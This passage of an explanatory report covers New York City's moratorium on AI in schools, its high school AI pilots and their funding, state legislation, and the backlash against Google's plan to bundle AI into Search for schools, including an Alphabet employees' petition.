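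The rules bear directly on the dispute with Google because they have to cover AI built into products that schools already use. On September 2, two months before Google's announcement, a reporter asked what would happen to Amira, a reading tutor, to the AI in HMH's curriculum, and to Gemini on students' Chromebooks, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). Ailish Brady, the mayor's senior education adviser, answered that the city would turn the AI off wherever it could. A product whose AI could not be turned off would be "taken off the board entirely in our schools."

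Brady mentioned Amira and HMH but not Gemini or Search. Applied literally, though, that standard excludes Google Search up to eighth grade, and it did so before November, because administrators could not turn off the AI in Search then either. It is unclear whether the city ever applied it. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported on the day that officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 programs but had not named them. Axios warned the following week that school bans might be hard to enforce because Gemini could appear when students searched on their Chromebooks. If the Moratorium Coalition was right in November that every pupil's account came with AI Mode, the ban had failed to exclude Search.

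Google's new default would close that gap. If the city does nothing in early 2027, its younger pupils will lose Search and the city will be following its own rule. To turn Search on, the city would have to make an exception for Google, though Mamdani said in September that he did not care how big or profitable a company was or how long the city had worked with it.

The Technology in Schools Coalition, the panel the city asked to recommend what should follow the moratorium, is not due to report until April 2027. The city will probably have to choose before then.

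### The high school pilots

Any high school can apply to use one of the five AI programs in the pilots that the coalition wants the mayor to cancel.

| Program | What students do with it | Expected time per student |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence, in English classes | One activity of 10–15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Get step-by-step coaching in math and explain their reasoning | 20 minutes a week, never as homework |
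| Brisk Teaching | Practice on texts or videos that the teacher has chosen | 20–40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Use AI applications made for one assignment and check the results for bias | 45 minutes a week, with two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Develop an AI solution to a local problem over a semester | One class period a week |

Each school can run the programs in at most five classes, with a trained teacher supervising, and each student can be in only one pilot. If the third of students outside the moratorium are all in high school, the cap of 50,000 would let about one in six high school students take part.

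Mamdani justified treating teenagers differently by comparing AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use safely but a sixteen-year-old should learn to use. He said teenagers are growing up surrounded by AI and it would be irresponsible not to prepare them. Samuels also cited the jobs they would soon be applying for. State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former middle school math teacher, said the education department gave teachers no guidance in the late 2010s when an app called Photomath began solving problems from a photograph and writing out every step. For that reason, he preferred that the city test such tools under rules.

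Preparing teenagers for AI may not require the pilots. Every high school student is already due to take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, where it goes wrong and how it affects privacy. The letter Councilwoman Aviles drafted would have allowed such teaching during a full pause. The students at the mayor's demonstration seem to have shared some of the coalition's concerns. Assemblymember Jo Anne Simon, who met them, said they wanted to think critically, not have AI hand them answers.

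The pilots make more sense as a way to find out whether these programs help. The mayor promised to monitor each pilot and evaluate its impact, but the school system says only that it is still developing "a limited evaluation plan." Its standard software review covers privacy and security, and the system can't yet assess bias or how well a program teaches. Unless the city compares the pilot classes with similar classes that don't use the programs, it won't learn whether Edia helps students learn more math, only whether teachers and students like it. Existing trials of AI tutors have found both gains and losses, so the city can't safely assume that the programs will help.

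Mamdani was stricter about evidence for younger children. He said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, except research paid for by companies that stand to profit. That exception would cover Google DeepMind's trial in Sierra Leone. But his prepared remarks cited no study showing that the five programs help older students.

His remarks about profit are also awkward. When he introduced the pilots, he said, "We know the purpose of AI companies," and promised to refuse "to surrender our classrooms to profit motives." Two of the five programs come from nonprofits, but another comes from the chipmaker Intel, so critics can fairly ask why profit disqualifies Google and not Intel.

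The mayor can reasonably answer that his November statement was about who decides. The city chose these programs, limited their use to minutes a week and can drop them after a year, whereas Google decided on its own to put AI into Search. The pilots are therefore consistent with his objection to Google, but this distinction does not satisfy the Moratorium Coalition, which objects to generative AI in classrooms even when the city chooses it. Mamdani also stressed that none of the programs was a chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude, but a parent may see little difference between a chatbot and software that coaches a child through a math problem.

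### Whether Google pays for them

The coalition told parents that Google funds several of the pilots. There is good evidence that Google has a financial link to Playlab, one of the five makers, but not that Google is paying for the city's pilot.

Google's *Our latest commitments in AI and learning* lists Playlab among the first recipients of a $30 million fund run by Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm. Playlab was to work with nonprofits to train teachers and introduce AI programs in schools. In an earlier funding round of more than $25 million, Google supported a teacher-training initiative with Playlab as a partner. Neither announcement mentions New York's pilots or gives the amount Playlab received.

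Other funders have closer ties to the city's schools. The Gates Foundation committed $495,000 to Playlab in October 2025 for an eleven-month project to give the city's instructional leaders AI tools for new math curricula, according to the foundation's *Playlab* (2025). aiEDU, a nonprofit that teaches about AI, said the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave $400,000 for a curriculum that aiEDU was developing with Quill. Google could have funded Quill or the others separately, so these grants don't disprove the coalition's claim. But the coalition would have to name at least one more program to justify the word "several".

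Even in Playlab's case, Google funds the maker rather than the pilot. The city could probably still run all five pilots if Google stopped its grants.

Some of the suspicion concerns education department officials' ties to Google. NYC Public School Parents (2026), a blog critical of the department's AI plans, reported in April that the department's chief academic officer, Miatheresa Pate, had been named a Google GSV Education Innovation Fellow. It also reported that at least seven senior officials, including Pate, had just attended a Google-subsidized education technology conference in San Diego. These ties explain why parents might worry about Google's influence, but they do not show that Google had any say in choosing the five programs.

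### Albany and the New York Focus Act

The New York Focus Act matters more than the mayor's September policy because a state law could bind every district in New York and would stay in force until lawmakers changed it. The mayor's policy applies only to the city and can lapse after one year.

Pak's account of the rally does not describe what limits the bill would set on screens, AI and educational technology, how far it had progressed or who opposed it, so it is hard to tell whether the bill would affect the AI in Google Search.

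In September Senator Gounardes, who is promoting the bill, thanked Mamdani and Samuels for the new city rules, calling them an important step toward putting "our kids' needs" ahead of "Big Tech's profits." He praised the "smart, thoughtful guardrails" on technology in a policy that included the pilots. Two months later he spoke at a rally called by a coalition that wanted those pilots gone. He may have changed his mind, but more likely he wants tighter regulation and is happy to work with people who want a ban.

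Robert Carroll, who chairs the State Assembly's committee on libraries and education technology, said in September that he had legislation "very similar" to the city's policy and that the city was "blazing a path" for the state. It is unclear whether his bill is the Assembly version of the Focus Act or a separate one. Governor Kathy Hochul praised the mayor's moratorium but did not commit to a state law.

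The state's ban on cellphones in schools shows that Albany is willing to act. Brisport said lawmakers had more than a decade of evidence about phones and social media when they passed the ban, and that he was glad the city was not waiting that long to deal with AI. Legislators who act this early will have less evidence.

They are also unlikely to act before Google does. Bills that have not passed lapse when the Legislature's two-year term ends in December 2026. Gounardes would have to reintroduce the Focus Act in January, when David Siffert takes his seat in the Assembly. Google's change could come within weeks of that.

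A law could still strengthen the schools' position. New York already requires every company that handles student information to sign an agreement on protecting that information. Legislators could presumably also require school software to include a working off switch for AI. Google might refuse and withdraw Search from schools across the state, but it would then risk losing all of New York's pupils to another search engine, a bigger loss than any single district can threaten.

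### Google's replies to the backlash

Google's early answers mostly restated the policy. At an online briefing, Chris Phillips said schools that simply wanted AI off "have the choice to not have Search on at all," according to Young (2026), in *More than 500 Google workers petition over schools Search rule*. Google's later clarification about separate switches did not change the AI inside Search.

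Google made its most conciliatory statement later in November, when a spokesperson told EdSurge that the approach "isn't final" and that Google would "continue to listen to feedback and evolve our approach." This left open the change that schools were asking for without promising it. Google had not published the final settings, so "isn't final" may mean only that it was still working out the details. On December 1, Merod was still describing the choice as Search with AI or no Search.

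Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts had tried to get a firmer answer in a November 9 letter to Sundar Pichai. He wrote that Google was putting schools in "an impossible position," urged it to reverse the policy and gave it until November 30 to reply. The letter could not compel Google to act, and it is unclear whether the company answered by the deadline.

Patricia Burch, an education professor at the University of Southern California, told Rubin that Google's concessions came "very late in the game" because companies and districts decide most of what children will use while designing products and negotiating contracts. New York could demand an AI switch when it next negotiates with a supplier, rather than learn later from a blog post that the product doesn't have one.

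Meanwhile, Los Angeles was working around the policy without Google's help. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026), an AP story carried by PBS News and published on November 27, reported that the district, which has half a million students, was blocking the AI features. The district had made no formal announcement, and Bridie Lee of Schools Beyond Screens LA said the move surprised parents and students. Merod says the district began blocking AI Overviews in September, so it may have extended the block in November, or families may not have noticed it until then.

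New York could do the same and keep Search while its new panel deliberates. That would give pupils roughly the search engine that NPR said protesters wanted, for as long as the filter worked. Los Angeles set a less encouraging precedent for parents who want a say in these decisions, because the district apparently did not tell parents it had done what they asked.

### The employees' petition

Some workers who build Google's products also wanted schools to be able to turn off the AI in Search and keep the rest of Search. On Thursday, November 19, the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, released a petition called "Let Students Search". The union addressed it to Pichai, Elizabeth Hamon Reid, the head of Search, and Phillips, who the union said oversees 3,800 employees.

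The petition argues that cutting schools off from Search contradicts Google's mission of making the world's information "universally accessible and useful". It also says that educators should decide how to bring AI into their lessons. Parul Koul, a Google software engineer and the union's president, said that decision "belongs to the educators leading it, not the executives who stand to profit," and declared solidarity with the teachers' unions that had been raising the alarm.

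The union also said the policy could damage Google's reputation with school districts, and that losing their business would threaten the job stability of staff. Rob Rose, a software engineer on the education team, said such decisions "erode the trust schools place in Google," and that the people who build and support the products bear the consequences. The workers' self-interest doesn't weaken this argument much, because employees who work with schools are well placed to know whether districts are thinking of leaving. Google's managers also have more reason to listen to a warning about lost customers than to an appeal to the company's mission.

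More than 500 people had signed the petition when the union announced it. Bloomberg later counted more than 540 employees and contractors, and by November 21 Carrillo and Schmitz put the number of employees above 550. By comparison, Alphabet has nearly 191,000 employees and the union about 1,400 members, according to Quartz (2026). In July, a petition for protection against layoffs had gathered more than 4,500 signatures, about eight times as many. Workers took that petition to executives' offices in Mountain View and slid copies under the doors of three who were out.

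Still, most of those 191,000 people have nothing to do with schools, and signing a public petition against an employer's policy carries some risk. The number of signatures shows that opposition inside Google went beyond a handful of activists, but not what most of the staff thought. The petition can't force Google to act, and by early December there was no sign that Pichai, Reid or Phillips had agreed to it.

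The campaign called a "Let Students Search" press conference for December 1 at 550 Washington Street, the site of the rally. There is no reliable account of who spoke or how many people came. Educators also called an event in San Francisco for December 4, but there is no confirmation that it took place.
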